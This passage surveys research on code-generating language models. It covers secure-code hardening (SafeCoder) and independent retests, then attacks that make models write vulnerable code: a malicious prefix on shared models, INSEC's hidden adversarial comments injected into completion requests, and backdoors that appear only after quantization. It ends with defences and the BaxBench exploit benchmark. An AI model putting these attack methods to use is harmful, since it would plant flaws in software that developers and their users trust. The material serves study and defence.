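Neither loss applies to the unmasked 91% of the code, and there is no KL loss, so the ordinary instruction data has to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour. Each training step draws an example from the combined pool. The model trains on the whole answer in the usual way if the example is ordinary, and with L_sec + L_vul if it is a security triple.

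He and colleagues trained code models on 33,000 coding instructions, and general-purpose models on 18,000 real user conversations with OpenAI and Anthropic models. This ordinary data outnumbered the security data by 12 to 1 for the code models and 5 to 1 for the general-purpose ones. They didn't correct the imbalance because the models became secure anyway, and because a small security set adds little training time.

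SafeCoder corrects an imbalance in its security data. It treats each combination of a CWE and a language as a class, and randomly duplicates examples in any class with fewer than k until it has k. The researchers set k to 20 for the code models and 40 for the general ones. To check that this helped, they trained the smallest model, StarCoder-1B, five times at each of several values of k. Higher values raised the average security rate and made the five runs more alike, with little further gain beyond 20. Duplication adds no new information, so when k is 20, a class with only one program gives the model 20 copies of that program.

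### Finding fixes automatically

Checking fixes by hand had limited SVEN's data to nine CWEs. For SafeCoder, He and colleagues automated the search for fixes, starting from more than 145 million commits in public GitHub projects.

A lightweight first filter searched commit messages for keywords, with a separate list for each CWE, and discarded commits that changed more than 40 lines or more than two files, since large commits usually contain unrelated changes. About 150,000 commits remained.

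Searching by keywords alone had spoiled the older datasets with false hits, so the second step was to run CodeQL on the whole repository before and after each commit. A commit counted as fixing a weakness if CodeQL reported that weakness in the old version but not in the new one. CodeQL could analyse only 25,000 of the repositories, mostly because the others depended on libraries it could not resolve. It confirmed a fix in 1,211 of those it analysed (4.9%).

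Two CWEs dominated the 1,211 triples, so He and colleagues removed some examples of the most common CWEs. They also removed a few that CodeQL had probably misjudged and added ten examples of null pointer dereference. The final set has 465 triples, covering 23 CWEs and six languages: Python (146), JavaScript (113), Ruby (82), C and C++ (53), Go (45) and Java (26).

Almost half of the triples concern cross-site scripting, SQL injection or unsafe deserialisation, in which a program rebuilds objects from stored data in a way that can run an attacker's code. Nine of the 23 CWEs have fewer than ten triples each, and the RSA weakness has seven. *Secure-Instruct*, which presents a rival method that generates its own training examples, identifies limited and imbalanced data as the main weakness of approaches like SafeCoder. He and colleagues converted the 803 pairs from SVEN to the same format and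 added them, bringing the total to 1,268 triples and 25 CWEs.

### What SafeCoder changed

He and colleagues trained six open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, each once with ordinary instruction tuning and once with SafeCoder. They tested the models on 60 scenarios: the 18 from the SVEN paper and 42 new ones, with at least one for every combination of CWE and language in the newly collected data. Each model wrote 100 programs per scenario, and CodeQL checked the valid ones. The prompt included both the instruction and the first lines of the answer, so the test still resembled code completion.

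| Model | Security rate, pretrained | Security rate, ordinary tuning | Security rate, SafeCoder | HumanEval pass@1, ordinary tuning | HumanEval pass@1, SafeCoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StarCoder-1B | 55.6 | 62.9 | 92.1 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| StarCoder-3B | 60.3 | 68.3 | 93.0 | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.0 | 66.6 | 91.2 | 36.8 | 35.9 |
| Phi-2-2.7B | 67.1 | 69.9 | 90.9 | 48.3 | 46.1 |
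| Llama2-7B | 55.8 | 59.2 | 89.2 | 13.3 | 11.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.5 | 63.1 | 89.6 | 35.2 | 33.7 |

With SafeCoder, the security rate rose from an average of 59% in the pretrained models to 91%. Ordinary tuning accounts for about 6 points of that rise. SafeCoder added 26 points over ordinary tuning, which is the fairer comparison. The gains were on weakness types the models had trained on and mostly did not carry over to others.

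In ablations on StarCoder-1B and Phi-2, He and colleagues removed one component at a time. Without the 465 new triples, the security rate fell to 74.1% for StarCoder-1B and 69.2% for Phi-2. The Phi-2 rate is no better than with ordinary tuning, so the SVEN data alone did not improve Phi-2's security rate on this test, most of which concerns weaknesses or languages that SVEN's data lacks. Removing the masks lowered the rate by 11 to 12 points. Removing the unlikelihood loss lowered it by 5 points for StarCoder-1B and 12 for Phi-2.

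He and colleagues also compared SafeCoder with SVEN on the same data. They ran SVEN with eight different weights on the KL loss, from 0.2 to 25.6. Higher weights gave models that programmed better but were less secure, while SafeCoder did well on both counts. However, their version of SVEN adjusted all of the model's parameters and used no prefixes, so the experiment compares two ways of training a chat model and provides little evidence about the small removable prefix that He and Vechev had published.

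### Does the security come free?

He and colleagues call the result "security-for-free", meaning that SafeCoder has a negligible effect on the model's usefulness. They tested usefulness with the benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP for programming, MMLU for general knowledge, and TruthfulQA for common misconceptions.

The claim holds up reasonably well on three of the four benchmarks. MMLU and TruthfulQA scores rose or fell by 3 points or less. MBPP scores hardly changed for four of the models, fell by 2.7 points for CodeLlama and rose by 5.6 for Phi-2. But the HumanEval pass@1 score fell for all six models, by 1.6 points on average. That drop is small compared with the 26-point gain in security, but it doesn't look like noise because it occurred in every model.

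A bigger problem is that SafeCoder's evaluation, like SVEN's, measures correctness and security on different tasks. If SafeCoder taught a model to avoid a dangerous database call by leaving out the call, HumanEval would hardly show it, and the 60 security scenarios have no functional tests. So a model could write working code less often on the tasks where security matters while both sets of scores stayed high.

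A separate doubt is that CodeQL both selected the 465 new triples and judged the output. He and colleagues also adapted the 42 new scenarios from examples in CodeQL's own repository. Suppose a programmer "fixes" a path traversal by passing the file name through a helper function that CodeQL cannot follow. CodeQL reports the flaw before the commit but not after it, so the pipeline stores a vulnerable program as the secure answer. The model learns to write such programs, and CodeQL passes them in the test. Such an error raises the score, whereas a random labelling error would tend to lower it.

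The gain still reflects some real improvement in security. A 2048-bit key is stronger than a 1024-bit one, and people had checked the 803 pairs from SVEN by hand. But the 91% measures how often CodeQL flags no problem, and finding out how much of that code is secure requires a different check. Three groups outside ETH have since tried other checks, other tasks or both.

### CodeGuard+: the same programs, with unit tests

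In *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024), Fu, Baker and colleagues retested SVEN but not SafeCoder. Their benchmark, CodeGuard+, has 91 prompts in Python and C/C++ covering 34 CWEs. They took 31 from the Copilot study and the rest from another collection of security prompts, and wrote unit tests for all of them.

Many of the original prompts were too vague to test. One asked for a web function that would "unsubscribe" an email address, without saying what that involved. Fu and colleagues specified that it should delete the address from a table called users, and replaced the database with one that runs from a local file. The tests check only whether a program works, so unsafe programs can pass. To check security, they used CodeQL and a second analyser, Sonar, and counted a program as secure only if neither found a flaw. Their rate of correct and secure programs therefore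 depends on analysers, whereas BaxBench tests security with exploits.

They ran CodeGen-2.7B with and without the secure prefix that He and Vechev had released, sampling ten programs per prompt and repeating the experiment ten times:

| Measure | CodeGen | With SVEN's prefix | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security rate | 53.65% | 71.91% | +18.26 |
| Programs that pass the unit tests | 49.89% | 42.95% | −6.94 |
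| Secure share of correct programs | 40.86% | 51.80% | +10.94 |
| Correct-and-secure rate | 26.07% | 29.14% | +3.07 |

(Fu and colleagues average each measure over the prompts, so the last row is not the product of the two above it.)

About a sixth of the gain in security rate remains when programs must also work. The prefix made working programs more secure, but it also made fewer programs work. The gain in security rate was already smaller than the 33 points in the SVEN paper, partly because 58 of the 91 prompts concern CWEs that SVEN wasn't trained on.

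Missing training data can't explain everything, because the same thing happened within SVEN's nine CWEs. On 11 of the 33 prompts for those CWEs, the prefix left the security rate as high as before or higher, yet lowered the correct-and-secure rate. On one cross-site scripting prompt the security rate rose from 22.8% to 100%, while the share of programs that were both correct and secure fell from 18% to 4%. The worst case was the unsubscribe prompt, where that share fell by 74 points. With the prefix, one of the programs ended like this:

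```python
cursor.execute("SELECT ?", (email,))
```

This is a parameterised query, the standard fix for SQL injection, but it only returns the email address and doesn't delete anyone. The prefix had taught the model what a safe query looks like, but the model didn't write one that completed the task. When asked to write a function that pings a web address, the model with the prefix produced only comments, which are secure but do nothing.

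Changing how the model picks tokens mattered more than adding the prefix. With beam sampling, which develops several candidate programs in parallel and keeps the more probable ones, CodeGen without the prefix reached a correct-and-secure rate of 33.77%, compared with 29.14% for SVEN with ordinary sampling. Adding the prefix under beam sampling raised the rate by 2.5 points.

Fu and colleagues then forced the output to contain certain phrases, such as `escape` or a check on an array index, and to avoid others. This raised plain CodeGen to 51.25%. The comparison somewhat favors their method, because a person has to write the right phrases for each prompt, while SVEN's user doesn't need to know which weakness to expect. Their procedure could also generate up to 100 programs to get ten that met the constraints.

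### A larger retest with three analysers

SafeCoder was first tested for security and correctness together another year later. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, later retitled *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, applied SVEN, SafeCoder and two other methods to five open models. They used two sets of Python tasks with unit tests: BigCodeBench (1,140 tasks) and SecCodePLT+ (1,201 tasks), an extended version of a security benchmark. A program counted as secure only if three static analysers (CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer) all found nothing.

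The analysers' results differed widely. CodeQL gave nearly every model a security rate close to 100%, hardened or not, so its scores barely distinguished the two. For Qwen2.5-Coder with SafeCoder on BigCodeBench, CodeQL rated 99% of programs secure, Bandit 75% and Bearer 65%. Dai and colleagues also inspected a small sample of programs from Mistral with SVEN. Of the 21 that they judged vulnerable, CodeQL had caught two, Bandit three and Bearer nine. Two large language models tried as judges caught 20 and 21, but also wrongly flagged nearly all of the secure programs.

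When Dai and colleagues scored security and correctness together on BigCodeBench, SVEN and SafeCoder both did worse than the unhardened models. The result was the same with a gentler measure they devised, which gives partial credit to a secure program that passes only some of its tests. Such a program scores (e^p − 1) / (e − 1), where p is the share of tests it passes, so passing half of them earns 0.38.

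To see what had gone wrong, they looked at tasks where hardening had nothing to fix because the base model's program was already correct and secure. The table gives the share of those BigCodeBench tasks for which the hardened model's program was still secure but no longer worked.

| Base model | SVEN | SafeCoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CodeLlama-7B | 69% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 34% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 59% | 28% |
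| Mistral-7B | 72% | 84% |
| StarCoder-1B | 68% | 53% |

They then read the DeepSeek-Coder programs that had gone from working but insecure to broken but secure, according to the analysers. There were 69 of these with SVEN, and in three quarters of them the model had left out the code that contained the vulnerability. Of the 20 with SafeCoder, 12 had that code left out, and five were still vulnerable in ways the analysers had missed.

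These results are damaging, but they probably overstate the case against SafeCoder. Dai and colleagues compared it with the base model, not with a copy given the same instruction tuning without the security triples, so the comparison counts any harm from ordinary tuning against SafeCoder. Their base version of Qwen2.5-Coder had already gone through instruction tuning, a case that He and colleagues say SafeCoder doesn't address. A Mistral model that breaks 84% of its good programs is also hard to reconcile with the SafeCoder paper, where the same kind of training raised Mistral's HumanEval score from 27.2% to 33.7%. BigCodeBench tasks are harder and use more libraries, which may explain part of the gap, and different training settings or prompt formats could also contribute.

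The tasks are not always a fair test of security. One requires the program to run a backup script that the user supplies. Dai and colleagues count running the script unchecked as OS command injection and fault CodeQL for not flagging this, even though the task asks for the script to be run. On SecCodePLT+, GPT-4o passed all the tests for only 9% of the tasks, which left little room to see whether any method helped or hurt.

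### Altered prompts

A third group tested whether the hardening holds up when users phrase things differently. In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the comments in the original test prompts but kept the rest of each task the same. They measured the security rate with CodeQL, as the ETH papers had.

Rewriting the comments as a beginner's informal questions lowered SVEN's security rate on CodeGen-2.7B by about 9 points, from 93.7%, and SafeCoder's rate on CodeLlama-7B from 89.0% to 86.3%. Shortening the comments to a single line lowered SafeCoder's rate by about 2 points.

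The most effective rewrite inverted any advice about security, so that "validate inputs" became "disable input validation". This lowered SVEN's rate by 13 points and SafeCoder's by 8. A programmer who writes such a comment is asking for insecure code, so a model that complies is following instructions, although Tessa and colleagues treat the drop as a failure of the hardening. Even with the inverted advice, SafeCoder's rate was 80.6%, well above the 66.6% that He and colleagues measured for CodeLlama with ordinary tuning and non-adversarial prompts.

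So by the original measure, most of the gain remains after rewording. But the SVEN result qualifies He and Vechev's finding that small changes to one SQL injection prompt left the prefix's effect intact. The inverted comments also weakened the prefix trained to produce vulnerable code, raising its security rate from 35.2% to 46.3%. Text in the prompt can evidently weaken the effect of either prefix.

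Tessa and colleagues then scored security and correctness together on 67 Python tasks from CodeSecEval, a benchmark whose unit tests check both. Each model had ten attempts per task.

| Measure (share of all attempts) | SVEN | SafeCoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CodeQL finds no flaw | 66.3% | 64.8% |
| Program does not run properly | 46.0% | 37.0% |
| Passes the functional and security tests | 5.8% | 3.0% |

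The gap between the first row and the last is the audit's main result, and it is further evidence that a clean CodeQL report means little by itself. It doesn't show that hardening failed, because the main results give no score for CodeGen or CodeLlama without hardening, and an unhardened model might also have scored 3% or 6%. Low scores are normal on this benchmark. *Toward Secure Code Generation* (2024), the paper that introduced CodeSecEval, found that under ordinary conditions models pass the benchmark's security tests much less often than its functional tests.

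The audit by Tessa and colleagues also reports a stricter "consensus" rate, which counts only programs that pass the unit tests and satisfy CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o. The rate is 7.0% for SVEN and 10.2% for SafeCoder. A stricter rule cannot let more programs through, so these figures can't fit that definition. They nearly match the shares that GPT-4o alone judged secure (7.0% and 10.1%), which suggests that the calculation left out the unit tests.

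When the joint test used the informal questions, SafeCoder produced a program in only 46% of attempts, down from 73% with the original prompts, and SVEN in 56%, down from 79%. The remaining attempts produced refusals or empty answers, which the original security rate excludes.

*Position* (2026), a short paper for an AAAI symposium by members of the same group, describes a vulnerability that CodeQL missed. With SVEN's prefix, a model wrote a login function that decodes a token from the user's request and passes it to `cPickle.loads`, a Python function that can run code hidden in the data it loads, so an attacker could take over the server. Bandit and GPT-4o both flagged the line. CodeQL reported nothing, because it stopped tracking the token when the code entered a `try` block. SVEN had no training examples of this weakness, so the prefix is not much to blame for the flaw, but a CodeQL-based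 security rate would have counted the function as secure.

Both methods had poor joint scores partly because the models were old. *DeepGuard* (2026), which presents a competing method, reports a correct-and-secure rate of 70.47% for SVEN on the newer Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, more than twice what Fu and colleagues found with CodeGen. The paper's own method reached 80.76% on the same test. A stronger model writes more working programs with or without hardening, so a high score doesn't measure how much SVEN contributed.

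He and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply to any of the retests. The ETH group did change its practice with BaxBench, which came a year after SafeCoder and scores correctness and security on the same programs.

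## Attacks that make a code model write vulnerable programs

Training that makes a model's code safer can also be used to make it less safe, as with SVEN's second prefix. An attacker who publishes a model can change its weights, while one who writes an editor plug-in can change only the text that the editor sends to a model on another company's servers. The ETH group has studied both kinds of attack.

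### Redistributing a model with the vulnerable prefix

He and Vechev warn that an attacker could attach the vulnerable prefix to an open model and upload the result to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, or use the prefix in their own completion service. The prefix works on a model that someone else has already trained, whereas older poisoning attacks require the attacker to tamper with the model's training data or fine-tune its weights.

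Programmers tend to judge a completion tool by whether its code works and would soon drop one that got worse at ordinary tasks. The vulnerable prefix hardly changed CodeGen's HumanEval scores, and vulnerable code can handle ordinary input correctly, so neither that benchmark nor casual use is likely to reveal the attack. CodeGen wrote vulnerable code about 40% of the time even without the prefix, so a user who found a flaw would have no particular reason to suspect tampering.

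However, the HumanEval scores don't measure whether the vulnerable programs worked. If they often failed, users would most closely inspect the code the attacker wants them to accept.

Security testing can catch this attack because the model is already insecure when it is uploaded. Running CodeQL on a few hundred completions from both the uploaded model and the original should show the difference. Downloading the model from its original developer avoids the problem.

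### Adding a hidden comment to the prompt (INSEC)

Many programmers use commercial services, whose model weights an attacker can't access. *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (Jenko, Mündler and colleagues, 2024) presents INSEC, a method that attacks these services through their input. INSEC adds a short comment to the code that the editor sends to the service, on the line above the place to complete. The attacker's software does this in the background, so the user doesn't see the comment.

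The attacker in this threat model can send requests and read the completions, but has no access to the weights, the training data or the token probabilities. The attack must often produce vulnerable completions where security matters, without stopping the service from writing working code or slowing it down. To save time, INSEC puts the same comment into every request without analysing it, whether or not the task involves security.

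An automated search finds the comment in advance. It maintains a pool of candidates, randomly changes some of their tokens, measures how often each one leads to vulnerable code on a few practice tasks, and keeps the best. Each comment targets one CWE and is about five to ten tokens long. Most make little sense to a human reader because they mix words and bits of code with emoji and characters from other scripts.

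He and Vechev found that a plain comment announcing vulnerable code had no effect on CodeGen. INSEC's comments do have an effect, which Jenko and colleagues attribute partly to the models' ability to follow instructions. They also note that the models have already learned to write many vulnerabilities, so little is needed to elicit them.

The tests covered seven completion engines: StarCoder-3B, three sizes of StarCoder2, CodeLlama-7B, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and GitHub Copilot. They included 16 CWEs in five languages, with four tasks per CWE that the search had not used. Each engine wrote 100 completions per task, and CodeQL checked them. A manual check of these results found that CodeQL's verdicts were 98% accurate.

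The vulnerability rate, the share of completions with the targeted weakness, rose by around 50 percentage points across the engines. It went from 22% to 73% for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct. To measure correctness, Jenko and colleagues removed one line from solved HumanEval problems and had the engines fill it in. The pass rate fell by less than 22% in relative terms for every engine, and hardly at all for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and Copilot. On code from real GitHub repositories, the similarity between the suggested line and the original fell by 8.1% on average.

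Larger StarCoder2 models lost less correctness than smaller ones, probably because a capable model can ignore an odd comment that is irrelevant to the task. Jenko and colleagues worry that future models may therefore be even easier to attack, but they are extrapolating from completion models of 2023 and 2024. A stronger model might also learn to ignore the comment in security-sensitive code, and these tests can't show which effect would be larger.

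The attack's search cost at most $5.80 per CWE for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, at the prices of the time. For the open models, it took about six hours on one graphics processor, which cost $6 to $12. An attacker who doesn't know which weakness will matter can combine several comments. With four, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct still wrote mostly working code and the vulnerability rate stayed high. With all 16, the rate was almost double that of the unattacked model, but the code was correct less often.

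The harder part is getting between the programmer and the service. Jenko and colleagues built a plug-in for the editor Visual Studio Code that makes the installed Copilot extension add the comment, though they did not try to distribute it. Some malicious plug-ins have reached millions of downloads. But a plug-in can run any command the user can, so an attacker who gets one installed could do harm more directly by stealing passwords or editing the code. The advantage of manipulating Copilot's suggestions is that the flaw looks like an ordinary mistake by the model and may end up in software that the victim ships to other people.

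A company that resells access to a commercial model is a more convincing example of an attacker, because it handles every request as part of its normal business and has no other way into the customer's computer. Jenko and colleagues mention such wrapper services as another route for the attack.

The INSEC researchers suggest that providers warn users when the same string appears unusually often, clean up prompts before the model reads them, and interrupt the long runs of queries that the search needs. Interrupting the queries would help least, because an attacker can run most of the search on an open model at home. Comments found on StarCoder-3B and CodeLlama-7B raised GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct's vulnerability rate from 22% to 55% and 59%, respectively. Watching for repeated strings looks more promising, since INSEC sends the same string every time. A company can also compare the requests that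 leave its machines with the files its programmers have open.

Jenko and colleagues told the model developers about the attack 45 days before publishing it. They released their code but withheld the comments that worked.

### Hiding insecure behaviour until compression

People who run a model on their own computer often compress it to fit in memory. The usual method is quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to the nearest of a small set of values. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, weights of 0.06 and 0.14 both become 0.1, and the compressed model doesn't retain the original values. Two models that behave differently at full precision can therefore become identical when compressed.

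Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, built a model that writes secure code at full precision but insecure code once a user compresses it by rounding its weights. They first trained a model to write insecure code by swapping the secure and unsafe programs in SafeCoder's training. Next they calculated how far each weight could move without changing its rounded value. Then they trained the model with the normal version of SafeCoder but kept every weight within its range, so its rounded weights are exactly the same as the insecure model's.

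In Egashira and colleagues' threat model, the attacker uploads the full-precision model to Hugging Face and has no control after that. Users download the model and compress it themselves with standard software. The attacker doesn't need to know which method users will choose, because the training can keep each weight within the ranges for several methods at once. They targeted three methods that come with Hugging Face's library: LLM.int8(), which uses 8 bits per weight, and FP4 and NF4, which use 4.

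They measured the security rate with CodeQL on test cases for four Python weaknesses, the same four that they had trained on.

| Model | Original, full precision | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, LLM.int8() | Attacked, FP4 | Attacked, NF4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StarCoder-1B | 64.1% | 79.8% | 23.5% | 25.7% | 26.6% |
| StarCoder-3B | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8% | 7.2% | 5.6% |
| StarCoder-7B | 78.1% | 77.1% | 12.7% | 19.3% | 16.1% |
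| Phi-2 | 78.2% | 98.0% | 18.5% | 17.9% | 22.2% |

Before compression, the attacked versions of three of the four models looked more secure than the originals, which would make them attractive to a careful user. Compression itself doesn't explain the later drop in security, because the attack stopped working when Egashira and colleagues repeated the last training stage on StarCoder-1B without limiting the weights.

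Compressing the attacked Phi-2 also lowered its HumanEval score, from 48.7% to between 41.5% and 43.6%. A user would probably attribute the drop to ordinary rounding loss. The attack worked better on Phi-2 than on StarCoder-1B, which Egashira and colleagues attribute to Phi-2's larger weights. The largest weight in a block sets the spacing of the permitted values, so larger weights leave wider gaps and let the attacker adjust the weights more without changing the values they round to.

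The flaws CodeQL misses matter less here than they did for SafeCoder. Any missed flaws would make the compressed models even less secure than the table shows. The high scores at full precision are more doubtful, but the attacker only needs the model to look secure to someone who runs the same kind of test.

### The GGUF follow-up

The three compression methods in the 2024 paper are simple, and many people use more elaborate ones. The popular programs llama.cpp and ollama use GGUF, a file format for compressed models. Its most common compression methods, called k-quants, search for the spacing that gives each block of weights the smallest rounding error. Changing one weight can change the spacing and how the other weights in the block round, so an attacker can't calculate exact ranges.

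*Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) found that an attack can work with only approximate ranges. In the basic version, each weight may move only between its original and rounded values, and the weights that most affect the spacing between rounded values stay fixed. The compressed model is no longer guaranteed to stay the same, but most weights still round as before.

They attacked Llama 3.1 8B, which had a security rate of 71.5% before the attacks. Every attacked version scored at least 99.7% at full precision. The table shows the rates after compression, for attacks on a single format and for one attack on nine formats at once.

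| Format | Bits per weight (approximate) | Attack on this format only | Attack on nine formats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q2_K | 2 | 19.9% | 23.1% |
| Q3_K_M | 3 | 13.5% | 27.3% |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |
| Q5_K_M | 5 | 17.9% | 32.6% |
| Q6_K | 6 | 19.0% | 30.8% |

On the other four formats, the combined attack gave rates between 11.3% and 44.4%. 6-bit compression was about as easy to exploit as 2-bit, even though it changes the weights less. Except at 2 bits, the compressed models' HumanEval scores stayed within about five points of the original model's 37.9%.

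GGUF also makes the threat more realistic. Compressing a model this way takes more computing power, so volunteers often do it once and upload the result for everyone else. A well-meaning volunteer could compress an attacker's model and share the insecure version under a trusted name with users who never see the full-precision model. Hugging Face hosted more than 70,000 k-quant models when the paper came out. The attacker still has to persuade someone to use a modified model, because a volunteer who compresses the original developer's release doesn't spread the attack.

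Egashira and colleagues also tried the method on two other kinds of compression, using the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. With HQQ, the security rate fell from 88.4% to 13.0%, and with GPTQ from 96.0% to 42.6%. The same method almost completely failed to make the compressed model mention a brand name in its answers. Insecure code may be easier to plant because models already write a lot of it.

The ETH group has since found other ways to trigger hidden behaviour. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) uses pruning, which shrinks a model by setting some weights to zero. *Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) builds models that turn harmful when users fine-tune them on harmless data. *Widening the Gap* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) returns to quantization. Its attack plants a few very large weights that cause others to round to zero, and it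 also works on advanced methods such as AWQ and GPTQ. All three papers measure harms other than insecure code, such as needless refusals and answers to dangerous requests. Their results make it plausible that pruning or fine-tuning could trigger insecure code too, but they don't test this.

### Defences against the compression attacks

The simplest defence is to add a little random noise to the weights before compressing them. This pushes some weights across a rounding boundary, so the compressed model is no longer the one the attacker prepared. Egashira and colleagues tested it on the attacked Phi-2 with LLM.int8() in the 2024 paper:

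| Noise (standard deviation) | Security rate, full precision | Security rate, compressed | HumanEval, compressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.0% | 18.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.0001 | 97.9% | 32.6% | 47.0% |
| 0.001 | 98.4% | 97.5% | 47.8% |
| 0.01 | 99.8% | 98.8% | 13.8% |

Noise at a level of 0.001 removed the attack without harming the model, but a level of 0.01 ruined its ability to program. The best level also varies by model. In the GGUF tests, Qwen2.5-3B needed 0.001, while 0.0001 was enough for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.001 did it some damage. Egashira and colleagues found the best level for each model by trial and error and had no rule for predicting it.

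Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, replaced the random noise with a deliberate correction. Their method, QVec, compares each weight W with its rounded value Q(W) and moves the weight the opposite way before compressing it:

W′ = W − α · (Q(W) − W)

With permitted values 0.1 apart and α = 1, the correction moves a weight of 0.14 to 0.18, which rounds to 0.2 instead of 0.1. It moves a weight of 0.12 only to 0.14, which still rounds to 0.1. The correction therefore changes the rounded values of the weights that rounding would have moved furthest.

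On a StarCoder-1B model attacked through FP4, the security rate was 76.8% at full precision and 3.4% after compression. Noise raised it to 66.9%, and QVec to 90.0%. The results for NF4 were similar. With LLM.int8(), noise was enough to restore the full-precision rate, which was only 49%.

Seo, Park and Park (2026) point out in *ReQOR* that a defender using QVec has to know which harm to look for, because choosing α involves measuring how often the attack succeeds at different settings. A defender who already tests the compressed model for insecure code would have noticed the attack anyway. In Seo and colleagues' own tests, QVec also lowered scores on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU by about 5 to 11 points.

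Their alternative, ReQOR, adds a small correction to the compressed model that restores the original calculation where rounding changed it most. It needs only harmless sample text, and a compact version uses about 3% more memory. It also substantially reduced the success of the newer attack with very large weights, which the older defences largely failed to stop. Seo and colleagues tested it on inserted content, refusals and dangerous requests, so its effect on insecure code is unknown.

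Inspecting a model's weights is unlikely to reveal such an attack. *AGENTQ* (2026), which presents a related attack on models that use tools, reports that the attacked models' weight statistics matched a clean model's to three or four significant figures. It recommends running the same model at full precision and at each compression setting, and treating any difference in behaviour as a warning.

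That comparison is easy to make for insecure code, because the gap between 82.6% and 2.8% on StarCoder-3B would show up in a few dozen generated programs. Egashira and colleagues advised users to test the compressed model before deploying it, and asked sites such as Hugging Face to test uploads the same way. They said no such site did so in 2024. However, such a test finds only the weaknesses it checks for, so an attacker who planted a single uncommon one could still get past it. The developer would then have to catch the flaw in the generated code.

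## Attacking generated web backends with real exploits (BaxBench)

Most security scores in the earlier experiments come from static analysis, and few of the experiments also checked whether the same program worked. In BaxBench, a model writes a complete web application from a specification. Test scripts then start the application, check that it works, and attack it. Vero and colleagues released the benchmark in February 2025 and presented it that July at ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

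By then, several products promised to turn anyone into an app developer. LogicStar's *Introducing BaxBench* cites concern about the security and maintenance of such quickly made apps as a motive for the project, though BaxBench tests the language models behind these products rather than the products themselves.

### What a backend does

A web application usually has two parts. The frontend runs in the visitor's browser and displays the page. The backend runs on the operator's server, where it checks passwords, stores data and controls who can see what. When someone fills in a login form, the frontend sends the email address and password to an endpoint, which is an address on the server such as `/login`. The backend responds with a status code, such as 200 if the login succeeded or 401 if it failed.

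Anyone who can reach the server can bypass the frontend and write a request by hand, with anything in any field, so a backend has to treat every request as possibly hostile. Vero and colleagues chose backends partly because of this exposure. They also point out that backends are the core of most web and cloud software and are hard to get right because they need several functions and often several files.

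Backends are also convenient to test. A request to `/login` looks the same whether the server runs Python or Rust, so writing an exploit requires knowing only the endpoint and the fields it accepts. The drawback is that BaxBench includes no C or C++, so it provides little evidence about the memory errors that made up much of SVEN's training data.

### 392 tasks from 28 specifications

BaxBench has 28 scenarios, each describing one small backend. Vero and colleagues combined every scenario with each of 14 web frameworks to make 392 tasks. A framework is a library that does the routine work of a web server, such as passing each request to the right function. Four of the frameworks are for Python (Django, Flask, FastAPI and aiohttp), and the others are for JavaScript, Go, PHP, Ruby and Rust.

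Each scenario has a short text description and a specification in OpenAPI, a standard format for listing an application's endpoints, the data each one accepts and the responses it returns. It also has functional tests and exploits, which security experts wrote by hand. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) counts one to four security tests per scenario, covering 13 CWEs in total.

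Some of the exploits are black-box attacks, such as SQL injection and path traversal, which only send malicious requests, as an outsider would. Others are white-box checks, which look at what the application leaves behind, such as passwords stored without encryption. These checks need access that an outsider wouldn't have. Von Arx and colleagues describe how the scripts can read the application's files and database and monitor how much of the server's resources it uses.

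All 14 versions of a scenario share one specification, so the experts had to write each exploit only once, and the frameworks can be compared. If a model's Django version resists an attack and its Rust version doesn't, the difference comes from the model's proficiency with each framework, the framework's built-in protections, or chance, because the task and the test are the same.

### From prompt to verdict: a login service

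One scenario asks for a service where users can register and log in. The prompt contains the specification and practical details such as the framework, the packages the model may use and the port on which the server must listen. In simplified form, the part about logging in looks roughly like this:

```yaml
/login:
  post:
    requestBody:
      email: string
      password: string
    responses:
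      200: Login successful
      401: Invalid credentials
```

The task gives no rule for storing passwords. Suppose the model chooses this for registration:

```python
@app.post("/register")
def register(user: NewUser):
    db.execute("INSERT INTO users VALUES (?, ?, ?)",
               (user.email, user.password, user.name))
```

The query is parameterised, so SQL injection fails here. But the function stores the password exactly as the user typed it.

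The test program copies the code into a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files and network, and starts the server. It first runs the functional tests, which register two users, one with the password `pass1`, and log in as each. The server replies with 200 both times, so the application is correct.

Next, a white-box exploit registers a user with a known password, opens the application's database and searches for that password, which it finds in plain text. This weakness, insufficiently protected credentials (CWE-522), lets anyone who obtains a copy of the database log in as any user. The application counts towards the model's correctness rate but not towards its correct-and-secure rate.

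The fix is to store a hash of the password, a scrambled version that is impractical to reverse. At login, the server hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. The functional tests pass with or without this fix.

### Results in early 2025

OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, wrote correct programs 62% of the time, more often than any other model tested. On average, exploits succeeded against about half of each model's correct programs. Vero and colleagues concluded that models were not ready to write such software unsupervised.

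On the project's website, Vero and colleagues summarise the early results by saying that 62% of the best model's programs either didn't work or contained a vulnerability, so the best correct-and-secure rate was 38%. This 62% is a different measure from o1's 62%.

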